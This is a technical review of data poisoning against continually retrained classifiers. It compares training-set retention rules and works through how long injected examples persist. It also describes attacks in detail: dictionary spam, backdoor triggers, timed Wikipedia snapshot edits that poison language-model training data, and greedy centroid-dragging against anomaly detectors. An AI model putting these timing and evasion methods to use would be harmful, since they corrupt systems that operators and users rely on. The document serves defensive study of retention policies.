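# Keeping a continually updated training set representative when an attacker injects examples

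## The updating loop, the attacker and the rules for keeping examples

In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples or labels in a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. It threatens any classifier (a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail) whose operator keeps training it on material that outsiders can send. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and many content moderation systems work this way, as do reward models, which learn from human judgements to score another model's outputs. The training set has limited room, so the operator needs a rule for which examples to add, keep and remove. An attacker who knows the rule can take it into account when choosing which examples to inject.

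Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every night on the messages its staff marked that day. When the current filter scores an unwanted advertisement too low to stop it, the recipient drags it from the inbox to the junk folder, which labels it as spam. Ultra Web Hosting's *Server Maintenance*, a help page for the company's customers, describes this arrangement, in which users move spam to a folder and the server periodically learns from it.

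The training program reads the folder at night. In the open-source filter SpamAssassin, this program is *sa-learn*. According to its manual, it skips any message it has already learned. It splits the rest into tokens (mostly words) and updates a database that records each token's count in spam, its count in "ham" (legitimate mail) and when it last appeared. The next morning, the filter starts scoring new mail with the updated counts. If the advertisement turns out to be a genuine invoice, running the program on it again with the correct label undoes the earlier training.

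Eviction may come months later. The Apache SpamAssassin wiki gives a default limit of 150,000 tokens for the database. Above that, an expiry run aims to cut the database to 75% of the limit, or 112,500 tokens, by dropping those that have gone unused longest. Each use updates a token's last-used time, so the run never drops common words. A sender who keeps mailing the same words can therefore keep them in the database too.

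Research on this problem mostly deals with whole examples rather than word counts. The stream is all the examples that arrive over time, clean and injected, in order of arrival. The working set is the examples kept at a given moment for the next training run. The retention rule determines which arrivals enter the working set and which stored examples leave it.

### Drift, and why the working set has a limit

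Operators update the training set because of drift, the legitimate change over time in the data a classifier must handle. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) gives the example of a login system that recognises people by their bodies or behaviour and must adapt when a valid user's way of walking changes. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes network traffic, whose normal profile depends on the time of day.

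Limiting the size of the training set saves memory and computation, and it also helps the model adapt to new data. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2019), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management*, reject retraining on all the data because there is too much of it and because the old data swamps the recent data, so the model hardly adapts. The detector that Kloft and Laskov studied can work from a running average, so memory is not its main bottleneck, but if it keeps every example, the average moves less and less as new ones arrive. More data also eventually adds little accuracy. SpamAssassin's developers found little improvement beyond about 5,000 messages.

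Forgetting can also discard useful data. When a holiday or a stock market fall temporarily disrupts normal patterns, a window of recent data may lose them before they return. In Twitter data that Hentschel and colleagues cite, almost a quarter of the top influencers had only paused posting, and a sliding window missed them. A longer window would help retain such data but adapt more slowly. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes this trade-off for anomaly detectors.

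An operator can update a model with new data in two ways. Incremental updating changes the existing model a little with each new example. In periodic retraining, as Laishram and Phoha describe it, examples collect in a buffer, and the operator trains a new model after a fixed interval or when performance drops below a threshold. SpamAssassin falls between the two because it learns in batches but adds each batch to running counts.

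The distinction matters for defence because a buffer leaves time for inspection. Laishram and Phoha put their filter between the buffer and training. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) points out that at retraining the operator knows which batch is new and can compare it with a model built on clean mail. In a first training set, by contrast, the attack messages are mixed in with the clean ones. The operator has this advantage only while the earlier model is clean, which may be hard to vouch for after a year of nightly updates.

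### The attacker

Results in this field depend heavily on what the attacker can change, how much of the stream they control, what they know and what they want.

Kloft and Laskov distinguish "append" permission, which lets an attacker send new examples but not alter stored ones, from "write" permission. Attackers also differ in their control over labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, let the attacker write any message body but assume that the victim always trains on the message as spam. The attacker can still do damage by filling spam with ordinary words, because the filter learns that those words indicate spam and starts to block legitimate mail. If the victim trained on attack mail as ham, the attacker could also get spam into the inbox. Laishram and Phoha's attacker inserts examples with the labels already reversed. Zhao, Zhu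 and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, classify attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both.

The attacker's share, written ν, is the fraction of arriving examples that the attacker controls. Kloft and Laskov treat each arrival as an attack with probability ν, because they expect an attacker to struggle to exceed a certain amount of the innocuous traffic. Nelson and colleagues made a filter useless with only 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, but the attacker's share was much larger when measured in words. The messages contained whole dictionaries, and at 204 messages (2% of the set), the version with an English dictionary of 98,568 words held about seven times as many tokens as all the original mail. Even at 1% of messages, the attack therefore supplied a large majority of the words. The share can also vary over time. Hentschel and colleagues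 note that under a rule that counts arrivals rather than hours, a large batch can push out older data early, so an attacker with a tiny share over the year may hold most of the working set for an afternoon.

Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that security must not rest on keeping the method secret. They also assume that the attacker always knows the trained model exactly, because an intruder who can listen to the same network traffic can train nearly the same detector. An adaptive attacker sees the current working set or model and chooses the next example accordingly. Spam senders often know less. In the attacks that Nelson and colleagues tried, the attacker's knowledge ranged from the victim's language to the text of a particular future email.

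Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed earlier experiments in which adding random words achieved nothing, while attacks that used feedback from the filter, such as non-delivery reports, were very effective. Retraining, even on poisoned data, stopped every attack in those experiments. That finding does not hold in general, since Nelson and colleagues attacked the retraining itself.

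Attackers also differ in their goals. One may want a single item misclassified, such as a fraudulent message that gets through or, in an example from Nelson and colleagues, a competitor's bid that never reaches the customer. Another may want to make the filter so inaccurate overall that the victim switches it off. A third may want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err only when an input contains a chosen pattern, or trigger, and leaves ordinary performance unchanged. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes appending the trigger to a tenth of the spam in the training set and switching the labels of those messages to non-spam, which requires control over labels as well as content.

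### The retention rules

In the table, k is the capacity of the working set, and the last column applies once the set is full.

| Rule | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every arrival | Nothing (k has no limit) |
| Oldest-out (sliding window) | Every arrival | The example with the oldest timestamp |
| Random-out | Every arrival | A stored example, chosen at random |
| Reservoir sampling | The i-th arrival, with probability k/i | A random member, only when an arrival enters |
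| Nearest-out | Every arrival | The stored example most similar to the new one |
| Quotas | Arrivals compete only for the places of their own class | A member of the same class |
| Admission filter | Only arrivals that pass a test | Depends on the rule behind the filter |

Quotas and admission filters are combined with another rule. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (2018), for example, gives each class a buffer of fixed size and runs it either as a reservoir or as a queue that drops its oldest member. Kloft and Laskov's simulations did not support their intuition that nearest-out would protect against floods. They had reasoned that a new message should mostly displace its own near-copies and leave the variety of the set intact. They also analyse average-out, which removes the mean of the set instead of a real example, for mathematical convenience.

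Random-out and reservoir sampling both evict at random, but they differ in how they admit new messages. With room for 10,000 messages, random-out always admits the millionth arrival, while a reservoir admits it with probability 1/100. In *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, Vitter credits the basic reservoir procedure to Alan Waterman and shows that it keeps a true random sample of all arrivals so far.

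The i-th arrival enters the set with probability k/i. Each later arrival j enters with probability k/j and, if it enters, replaces any given member with probability 1/k, so that member survives with probability 1 − 1/j, or (j − 1)/j. Multiplying these survival probabilities from arrival i + 1 to the present arrival t gives i/t. The i-th arrival is therefore in the set at time t with probability k/i × i/t = k/t, which is the same for the oldest example and the newest. Under random-out, a member survives each new arrival with probability 1 − 1/k however long the stream has run, so an example's chance of remaining falls exponentially with age and recent examples dominate.

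Aggarwal (2006) shows in *On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution* that an unbiased sample of a long stream contains few recent examples. If the stream has run for a year, the last hour makes up about 0.01% of the sample, or roughly one example in a working set of 10,000. He instead adds every arrival and deletes at random, which is the same as random-out once the set is full. Hentschel and colleagues generalise this to time-biased sampling, where the operator sets how fast an example's chance of being in the set declines with age. Under one of their settings, an example from 40 batches ago is a tenth as likely to be in the set as a new one.

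Some recent work still confuses random-out replacement with reservoir sampling. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) argues that "standard reservoir sampling" replaces outdated examples too slowly, but its formula has each arrival displace a given member with probability 1/k, which is random-out. In a true reservoir the probability is 1/t, which is far smaller in a long stream, so outdated examples would be replaced even more slowly. The mistake is serious for anyone comparing results on poisoning, because the two rules give an injected example very different chances of getting in and of staying. The admission formula is therefore worth checking even when a paper names its rule. *Distribution-Aware End-to-End Embedding for Streaming Numerical Features in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026), on predicting which advertisements people click,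 gives the true reservoir rule. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that uses both an oldest-out window for short-term memory and a reservoir for long-term memory.

### Two meanings of "representative"

A working set can represent either the stream, including injected examples, or the clean population, which is the mix of examples that would have arrived without an attacker. Reservoir sampling is designed to represent the stream, so if 5% of arrivals come from an attacker, about 5% of the reservoir will too, even when the sampling works as intended.

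If a subset of messages, such as those containing a certain phrase, has frequency p among clean arrivals and q among injected ones, its frequency in the stream is (1 − ν)p + νq. This differs from p by ν|q − p|, which is at most ν. A sample is called an ε-approximation of the stream if every subset of interest has a frequency in the sample within ε of its frequency in the stream. Frequencies in such a sample can therefore differ from those in the clean population by as much as ε + ν.

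A ν of 1% is probably harmless for the overall proportion of spam, but not for a hidden trigger. No clean message contains the trigger and every injected one does, so p is 0 and q is 1. About 1% of the sample therefore trains the model to respond to the trigger as the attacker intends, and no other examples contradict it.

An admission filter is meant to keep the working set representative of the clean population instead. But it can make the set less representative by rejecting a new kind of legitimate message, which may look as odd as an attack. Even without an attacker, clean mail drifts over time, so a uniform sample from the past three years represents this week's clean mail poorly.

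Most of the disagreements in the evidence come from this ambiguity. A reservoir can provably stay close to the stream whatever the attacker sends, and a model trained on that reservoir can still fail badly in experiments.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Kloft and Laskov argue that security properties "cannot be established experimentally", because security concerns what might happen as well as what happens on average. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. They showed, for instance, that poisoning their detector takes exponentially many examples when the operator keeps everything, but only linearly many under oldest-out. The assumptions are the weak point, because their analysis of an attacker with a limited share of the examples draws the clean ones from a distribution that never changes, although drift was the reason for discarding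 old examples.

Experiments give stronger evidence that an attack works than that a defence does. Nelson and colleagues broke a real filter with 1% of its training messages, which showed that such an attack is possible, at least on their collection of email. A defence that withstands an attack in the laboratory has been shown to withstand only that attack, and an adaptive attacker would try another. The test conditions may also be quite different from the intended use. Laishram and Phoha intended their filter for biometric logins but tested it on images of handwritten digits, against poison from one published method.

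Reports from deployed systems are the only source for what attackers do, including what share of the training examples they manage to inject, which the proofs assume. They rarely come with a comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the retention rule or something else stopped an attack. They also cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, so an operator who reports no poisoning may have missed it.

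## Calculations of how long injected examples stay

The retention rule determines how many training runs an injected example can affect once it is in the working set. For rules that don't depend on an example's content, a short calculation gives the expected number of injected examples in the set at any time. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is cited.

Suppose a working set has a capacity of k = 1,000 examples. After N = 10,000 clean examples have arrived, an attacker sends a burst of B = 200 examples, and only clean examples follow. In the formulas, m is the number of clean examples that have arrived since the burst ended.

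### One burst under each rule

If each new arrival replaces the oldest example, the window just after the burst holds the 200 injected examples and the 800 clean ones that came before them. The clean examples leave first, so all 200 injected examples stay for the next 800 arrivals. They then leave one at a time, and the last leaves at the 1,000th arrival. After m arrivals, with m between 800 and 1,000, k − m injected examples remain, where k = 1,000 is the window size.

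Under random-out, a stored example survives each new arrival with probability 1 − 1/k, here 0.999. When the burst ends, the last injected example is still in the set, the one before it has had to survive one arrival, and the first has had to survive 199. Adding the survival probabilities gives the expected number of injected examples in the set, k[1 − (1 − 1/k)^B], or about 181. Later injected examples have evicted the other 19 or so. Each clean arrival then multiplies the expected count by 0.999, so the count halves about every 693 arrivals.

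In a reservoir, every arrival so far has the same chance of being in the set, k divided by the length of the stream. The expected number of injected examples is therefore kB/(N + B + m), or about 20 just after the burst. The actual number varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 4. The expected number halves when the stream doubles in length, which takes another 10,200 arrivals. The formula assumes that the attacker plans the burst in advance. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) analyses an attacker who watches the sample and reacts to it.

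The table gives the expected number of injected examples in the set of 1,000. Its last row repeats the reservoir calculation for a burst that comes after only 1,000 clean arrivals.

| Rule | Just after the burst | After 800 clean arrivals | After 1,000 | After 3,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest-out | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random-out | 181 | 81 | 67 | 9 | under 0.01 |
| Reservoir, burst after 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
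| Reservoir, burst after 1,000 | 167 | 100 | 91 | 48 | 18 |

The best rule depends on when the operator checks the training set. Oldest-out is the worst of the three for the first 800 arrivals, but it is the only one guaranteed to remove every injected example by a known point. Random-out starts nearly as badly, but after about 2,400 arrivals it holds fewer injected examples than the reservoir. The reservoir does very well against a late burst and poorly against an early one, so an operator who uses it has most reason to check the data at the start. Keeping everything gives the same fractions as the reservoir (200 of 10,200, or about 2%), but none of the 200 ever leaves.

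Even 2% may be too much, since the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues needed only about 1% of the training messages.

### The price in drift

The same formulas describe how legitimate old data leaves a working set, because none of these rules depends on whether an example is clean. Suppose the data changes completely after 10,000 arrivals. After 1,000 more arrivals, new data makes up 100% of the window, about 63% of the random-out set (1 − 0.999^1,000) and about 9% of the reservoir (1,000/11,000). New data reaches 90% after 900 arrivals in the window, about 2,300 in the random-out set and 90,000 in the reservoir. The reservoir adapts slowly because it is less likely to admit later arrivals, which is also why it held only 20 examples from the late burst.

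Hentschel and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example, though without an attacker. Their classifier assigned each item to the most common class among its nearest neighbours in a working set of 1,000 items. The stream contained 11,000 normal items, then 1,000 in which the rare and common classes had swapped frequencies, then normal items again. When the disturbance began, the error rate rose from about 15% to 40% under every rule. The window recovered within about six batches of 100, while the uniform reservoir did not adapt. When the normal pattern returned, the window's error rate jumped to 40% again, because by then it held only abnormal items.

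They also tested a sample that favoured recent items, and one of its settings was almost identical to random-out with 1,000 places. Once the normal pattern returned, error in the worst tenth of batches averaged 42.1% for the window, 18.3% for the reservoir and 18.5% for the sample with this setting. That sample had the lowest average error of the three, at 15.7%, against 19.2% for the window and 21.3% for the reservoir.

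This result seems to favour random-out, but the disturbance was gentler than an attack. By the formula above, about 63% of the random-out set came from the disturbance when it ended. Those items did little harm because their labels were correct. With false labels, they would have outvoted the correct neighbours in many places.

### Time-biased sampling

An operator can choose a policy between random-out and the reservoir. In the original paper on time-biased reservoirs, Aggarwal makes the chance that an example is in the set proportional to e^(−λa), where a is the example's age in arrivals and λ is the rate of forgetting. Random-out is the case where λ is about 1/k, so the set's size, k, fixes the rate of forgetting.

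Aggarwal slows forgetting without enlarging the set by admitting each arrival with a constant probability p, which lowers λ to p/k. With p = 0.1 in the running example, the set contains about 20 injected examples after the burst, 18 after 1,000 clean arrivals, 15 after 3,000 and 7 after 10,000. The reservoir's figures are almost the same up to 3,000 arrivals. After a complete change in the data, the new kind makes up 63% of the set within 10,000 arrivals, compared with 50% of the reservoir. The gap widens later because a reservoir's admission probability keeps falling while p stays at 0.1.

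Aggarwal's method measures an example's age in arrivals. Hentschel and colleagues measure it in time, and their algorithm keeps the set within a fixed size even when the arrival rate varies. In their algorithm, each example's weight starts at 1 and fades with age, and its chance of being in the set is proportional to that weight. Measuring age in time helps against a flood at first but hurts later. Suppose 100 clean examples arrive each day, weights fade by about 10% a day, and an attacker sends 10,000 examples in one day. Random-out then holds almost no clean examples, while the time-based method still holds about 95. Ten days later, random-out holds about 368 injected examples and the time-based method about 778. The time-based method recovers more slowly because injected weights fade only as days pass, whereas under random-out each clean arrival can evict an injected example.

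The shape of the decay curve also affects how long injected examples stay. Hentschel and colleagues often used a quadratic curve instead of an exponential one. By their formula, an example's weight falls to 27% after 10 batches and is still about 1% after 100. An exponential curve with a rate of 0.10 per batch gives 37% and then less than 0.01%. The quadratic curve would remove most of a burst sooner but leave a few injected examples for much longer, which is worse if a handful is enough for a backdoor. In their tests on clean data, the two curves performed about equally. They also found that average accuracy was best at a faster forgetting rate than the one that best limited the worst errors, so an operator who tunes only for average accuracy will probably choose too fast a rate.

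### A steady attack

If the attacker sends a constant share ν of all arrivals, the expected number of injected examples in the training set is kν in the long run under each of these rules. Each rule selects k arrivals without regard to who sent them, so each selected example is injected with probability ν.

The three methods differ only in how fast they approach the long-run level. Suppose the injected fraction ν rises to 5% after N = 10,000 clean arrivals, and let m be the number of arrivals since then. With k = 1,000, the long-run level is 50 injected examples. The window reaches it after 1,000 arrivals. Random-out holds kν[1 − (1 − 1/k)^m] injected examples, which is 32 after 1,000 arrivals and 48 after 3,000. The reservoir holds kνm/(N + m), which is about 5 after 1,000 arrivals, 12 after 3,000, 25 after 10,000 and 45 after 90,000.

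When a set has k places and examples arrive one at a time, each example stays for k arrivals on average. With k = 1,000, a window keeps each example for exactly 1,000 arrivals, random-out keeps each for 1,000 on average, and Aggarwal's method with p = 0.1 gives each a one-in-ten chance of staying for 10,000 on average. Under all three, the 200 examples in the burst therefore stay for a combined 200,000 arrivals on average. Choosing among them can spread this total over a longer period but cannot reduce it. In a reservoir, the total for a late burst starts lower but keeps growing, and it passes 200,000 after about 17,500 further arrivals.

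The rules also differ in how much the count fluctuates when the attacker injects the same 5% in bursts. If the last 500 of every 10,000 arrivals are injected, the count swings between 0 and 500 in the window and between almost 0 and 394 under random-out. After 100,000 arrivals, the reservoir's expected count moves only between about 45 and 50. Without screening, the retention rule affects the timing and variance of the poisoned fraction but not its long-run average, which stays at ν.

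### Timing a burst before retraining

An attacker benefits from these swings when the operator trains at the peak. Suppose the operator retrains every 10,000 arrivals on a set of 1,000. If a burst of 200 injected examples ends just before training, all 200 are in the set under a window, and 181 under random-out. If the burst ends 5,000 arrivals earlier, none remain under a window and about one remains under random-out. With a reservoir, the attacker gains nothing by waiting, because every arrival so far is equally likely to be in the set at training time.

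*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes that the attacker knows when to inject, and adds that an attacker who does not know the training schedule has to inject repeatedly. In the window example, the attacker would have to supply 200 of every 1,000 arrivals to be sure that the window holds 200 injected examples whenever training happens. That is 2,000 per training interval instead of 200. Training at random times can thus force the attacker to inject ten times as many examples, but it helps little if the operator retrains every few hundred arrivals, since nearly any burst would then be in the window for at least one run. The detector in that paper also trains only on data that has triggered no alert, so the attacker has to change the readings gradually rather than all at once.

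*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures attacks by how long before the end of data collection the poisoning began and how long it lasted.

Many language models train on Wikipedia's official copies, which it makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so it reaches each one about as long after the start as it did last time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) used this to predict when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon reverts it. The paper estimates from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. The researchers made no malicious edits, and they expect that rate limits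 and bans would keep a real attacker well below those figures.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes two remedies. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. By the paper's calculation, this would protect 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply trusted corrections before releasing it, since 50% of reversions happen within five minutes but about 90% happen within a day. Both remedies work only if somebody recognises the edit as malicious.

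All the counts above assume periodic retraining. Under incremental updating, an example can leave the set while its effect remains in the model. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports experiments on this in federated learning, where many participants jointly update a shared model. When attackers took part only in the first 120 rounds, later clean rounds repaired the damage. Poisoning near the end of training was more effective and could last for 30 to 50 rounds. Attackers who started too late also did poorly because the poison took several rounds to work, so a good time to start in that setting is a little before the final rounds.

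### Class quotas

Operators use class quotas because a plain reservoir copies the stream's imbalance. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020) found in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* that a model trained with a plain reservoir of 1,000 images forgot the rare classes most.

*Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Chrysakis and Moens, 2020) introduced class-balanced reservoirs. The method stores every example until the set is full. After that, a new example from a class that has never been the largest in the set replaces a random member of the largest class. If its class is or has been the largest, the new example can replace only a member of its own class, with a probability equal to the number of examples stored from that class divided by the number seen from it. Chrysakis and Moens prove that the set then contains a uniform sample of each class, and that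 it keeps every example from a class with fewer arrivals than an equal share of the set.

The same protection applies to injected examples in a rare class. Suppose 10,000 arrivals include 100 clean examples of one class and 100 injected ones with the same label. A plain sample of 1,000 contains about 10 of each, so the injected examples make up 1% of the set. If the 1,000 places are instead divided equally among ten classes, this class gets 100 places and about 50 go to injected examples, or 5% of the set. Half the examples within the class are injected either way. The quota therefore gives the attacker five times as much influence on the model as a whole, but a model that learns each class separately would be about equally misled under both rules.

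Kim and colleagues make each class's quota proportional to its number of arrivals raised to a power ρ, which the operator sets between 0 (equal quotas) and 1 (the stream's proportions). If the other nine classes in the example are equally common, ρ = 0.5 gives the rare class about 45 places and the attacker about 23, or 2.3% of the set.

Injected examples are harder to remove than these shares suggest. The method of Chrysakis and Moens can evict a stored example only once its class is or has been the largest. If a class has 20 clean examples and an attacker adds 30, all 30 enter and stay for as long as the class remains small, however many examples of other classes arrive. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) describes a variant that keeps the reservoir's random admission but evicts from the class with the most stored examples. Late in a long stream, most of the 30 would fail to enter, but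 any that entered would be just as hard to remove.

Quotas work well against a flood of examples with a single label. Suppose each of ten classes has had 1,000 clean arrivals, and 10,000 injected examples then arrive with one label. The injected examples fill the whole set under oldest-out, but under equal quotas they take about 91 of that label's 100 places and none of the other 900. An attacker who controls labels can avoid this limit by spreading the flood across all ten classes.

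Balancing the classes at training time can have the same effect as balancing the set. Chrysakis and Moens also propose drawing stored examples for training with a probability inversely proportional to the number stored from their class. In the plain sample above, the rare class would then supply a tenth of the training draws. Its 10 injected examples would supply 5% of the draws, the same as under equal quotas, although they make up only 1% of the set.

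### Per-source caps

Capping the number of examples from each sender limits an attacker whatever labels the examples have. With a cap of 5 in the running example, a burst of 200 from one account leaves at most 5 in the set. The attacker needs 40 accounts to get all 200 into the window, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts. *Adaptive stratified reservoir sampling over heterogeneous data streams* (Al-Kateb and Lee, 2014) combines reservoir sampling with stratified sampling, which gives each group its own part of the sample. If the groups are senders, equal parts act as caps.

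Caps can also improve a model trained on clean data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), on learning from human judgements, shows that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains even if each rater supplies unlimited examples. Extra examples from the same raters average out the variation within each rater's judgements, but averaging out the differences between people requires more raters. If the two kinds of variation are equally large, an estimate from 1,000 people who give one judgement each has less than a fifth of the variance of an estimate from 100 people who give ten each.

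However, capped data underrepresents sources that legitimately send a lot. A bank that sends 5% of a company's mail would get 0.5% of the working set under a cap of 5. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) analyses the same problem for privacy, where caps limit how much any one person's data can affect published counts. It finds that the resulting bias depends on how much users differ and falls in proportion as the cap rises, so a population of similar users can have a low cap. A mail server has a few bulk senders and many occasional ones, so a low cap would probably bias its data more.

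## Proofs for an anomaly detector with a fixed-size training set

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far injected examples move a model, which can't be determined by counting the injected examples in the working set. They chose the centroid anomaly detector because it is simple enough for proofs. Several intrusion detection systems use it because it is fast. It learns from normal traffic alone, without labels. The detector turns each request to a server into a point in space and averages the stored points to get a centre, c. It accepts a new point as normal if it lies within a fixed distance r of c, and otherwise raises an alarm.

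In the online version, every point that passes the distance test enters the working set and shifts the centre, while rejected points have no effect. The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov argue that operators usually tune it by hand after inspecting false alarms, and that if the detector learned the radius itself, attackers could poison that too.

### Dragging the centre

Suppose an attacker has an exploit (a request that would break into the server) whose point A lies outside the accepted region, so sending it now would raise an alarm. The attacker first sends other requests whose points lie just inside the region's edge, on the side facing A. The detector accepts each one and averages it in, so the centre moves slightly towards A and the region moves with it. The next request can then lie slightly further out. Once the region covers A, the exploit gets through.

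Under the classification Barreno, Nelson and colleagues give in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, this is a causative integrity attack, because the attacker uses the training data to get malicious items accepted.

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement D, which is how far the centre has moved towards A, in units of the radius. If c₀ is the original centre and a is the vector of length 1 that points from c₀ to A, then after i attack points

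D_i = (c_i − c₀)·a / r.

An exploit that starts 0.2 radii outside the accepted region gets through when D reaches 0.2.

### Keeping every example

*Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (Nelson and Joseph, 2006) analyses a detector that never discards any points, and Kloft and Laskov give their own proof of the result. The detector starts with n clean points, and the attacker supplies every point after that.

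Adding a point x to a set moves the mean by (x − c)/m, where m is the size of the set after the addition. The detector accepts x only if it lies within r of c, so one point can move the centre by at most r/m. The attacker achieves this maximum by placing x exactly at the edge, at c + ra. The i-th attack point brings the set to n + i points and so adds 1/(n + i) to D. The total is

D_i = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

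The logarithm is the area under the curve 1/x from n to n + i, which slightly exceeds the sum. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 19,086 points, and each further radius multiplies this minimum by almost three.

The growing average that makes the detector slow to follow drift therefore slows the attack too.

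### Keeping a fixed number of examples

Average-out is the simplest fixed-size rule to analyse. It removes the mean of the set rather than a real point. The update is c + (x − c)/n, with n constant, so each attack point at the edge adds 1/n to D, and the displacement after i attack points is exactly i/n. With n = 1,000, a displacement of three radii takes 3,000 points instead of 19,086.

Under random-out, the update is c + (x − x_old)/n, where x_old is the randomly chosen point that is removed. The expected value of x_old is c, so the expected movement is the same as under average-out, and the expected displacement is again i/n.

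In their 2010 technical report, Kloft and Laskov argue, without a separate theorem, that oldest-out is "essentially equivalent" to average-out because the attacker knows in advance which point will leave under both rules. The effort grows linearly over long distances, but the attack is faster than i/n. During the first n arrivals, the window discards clean points, which lie around c₀ on average, while the centre has already moved ahead of them. Each attack point therefore adds (1 + D)/n instead of 1/n, and D grows as e^(i/n) − 1, reaching about 1.72 when the last clean point leaves. The window then starts discarding old attack points, and growth settles at about 2/n per arrival, twice the rate under average-out. With n = 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes about 1,670 points, so the figure of 3,000 overstates how well a sliding window resists the attack.

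The table gives the approximate number of attack points for n = 1,000 when the attacker supplies every arrival. The three smallest displacements are distances that Kloft and Laskov measured for real web exploits.

| Displacement needed | Keep everything | Average-out (and random-out in expectation) | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| 0.107 | 113 | 107 | 102 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 | 165 |
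| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

Exponential and linear effort differ greatly at three radii but only slightly at the distances of the real exploits. For the most distant exploit, at 0.179 radii, an attacker has to send only about 10% more points when the operator keeps everything than under average-out. An operator who gave up adaptation to drift for the exponential guarantee would therefore gain very little in this application.

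Kloft and Laskov suggest a large working set as a compromise, since the attacker's effort under a fixed-size rule is proportional to the set's size, n. If the set is ten times as large, the attack takes ten times as long, but the detector also adapts to drift ten times more slowly.

A reservoir gives the attacker the same shrinking steps, on average, as keeping everything.

### Nearest-out

Nearest-out is harder to analyse because the attacker's choice of new point also determines which stored point it replaces. Each stored point x_j has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to x_j than to any other stored point. A new point x in this cell replaces x_j and moves the centre by (x − x_j)/n.

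For each cell, the attacker looks for the point x within both the cell and the accepted region that maximises (x − x_j)·a. This point is usually at a corner of the cell or where the cell meets the edge of the accepted region. Standard optimisation software can find it, because every condition is linear except the one for the radius. The attacker then compares the results for all n cells and sends the point that moves the centre most.

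Near-copies would mostly displace one another. The attacker therefore sends a point that is as far ahead of a chosen clean point as possible while still being barely closer to that clean point than to any other point.

As the accepted region moves, a clean point's cell may fall entirely outside it. No accepted point can then evict that clean point, so it stays in the set and holds the centre back. To avoid this, the attacker checks whether the next move would put a cell entirely outside the region and, if so, evicts that cell's point first.

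The attack is greedy, making the largest possible movement at each step. Kloft and Laskov prove that this is also the best long-term plan against average-out and against a detector that keeps everything. They could not prove this for nearest-out, so another attack sequence might do better there than their results suggest.

They simulated the attack on artificial data, starting with 100 points drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. They set the radius so that about 0.1% of clean points would raise an alarm, chose a random direction and ran 500 attack steps, enough to replace the whole set five times. They averaged the results over 10 runs. Displacement grew linearly in every case. In two dimensions, the attack progressed about as slowly over these 500 steps as it would against a detector that keeps everything. It progressed faster as the number of dimensions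 rose, and in high dimensions nearest-out did worse than average-out.

A rough geometric argument explains the effect of dimension. Suppose the n cells are balls that fill the accepted region. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so each cell has a radius of about r/n^(1/d). An attack point can get about this far ahead of the point it replaces, which gives a speed of n^(−1/d) relative to average-out. For n = 100, this is 0.1 in 2 dimensions, 0.56 in 8 and 0.95 in 100. The simulated speed exceeded 1, which this estimate cannot do, so the estimate explains the trend better than the exact values. Nearest-out can be worse than average-out because the attacker can sometimes evict a point behind the centre, which moves the mean further than evicting a point at the centre.

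### The attack on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov then tested nearest-out on real requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and used a random sample of 2,950. For the malicious requests, they generated 69 instances of 20 exploits with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into.

The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Each of the 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences is a dimension, but about 250 combinations of these dimensions captured 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. Even 250 dimensions are enough for the theory to predict an attack about as fast as one on average-out.

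The attacker also has to turn the ideal point into a request that a server will process. Finding the byte string that best matches a given point is computationally intractable in general, so Kloft and Laskov joined pieces of ordinary requests in roughly the right proportions. They could put the result in the body of a GET request, since servers ignore the body. This makes requests longer, which an operator might notice.

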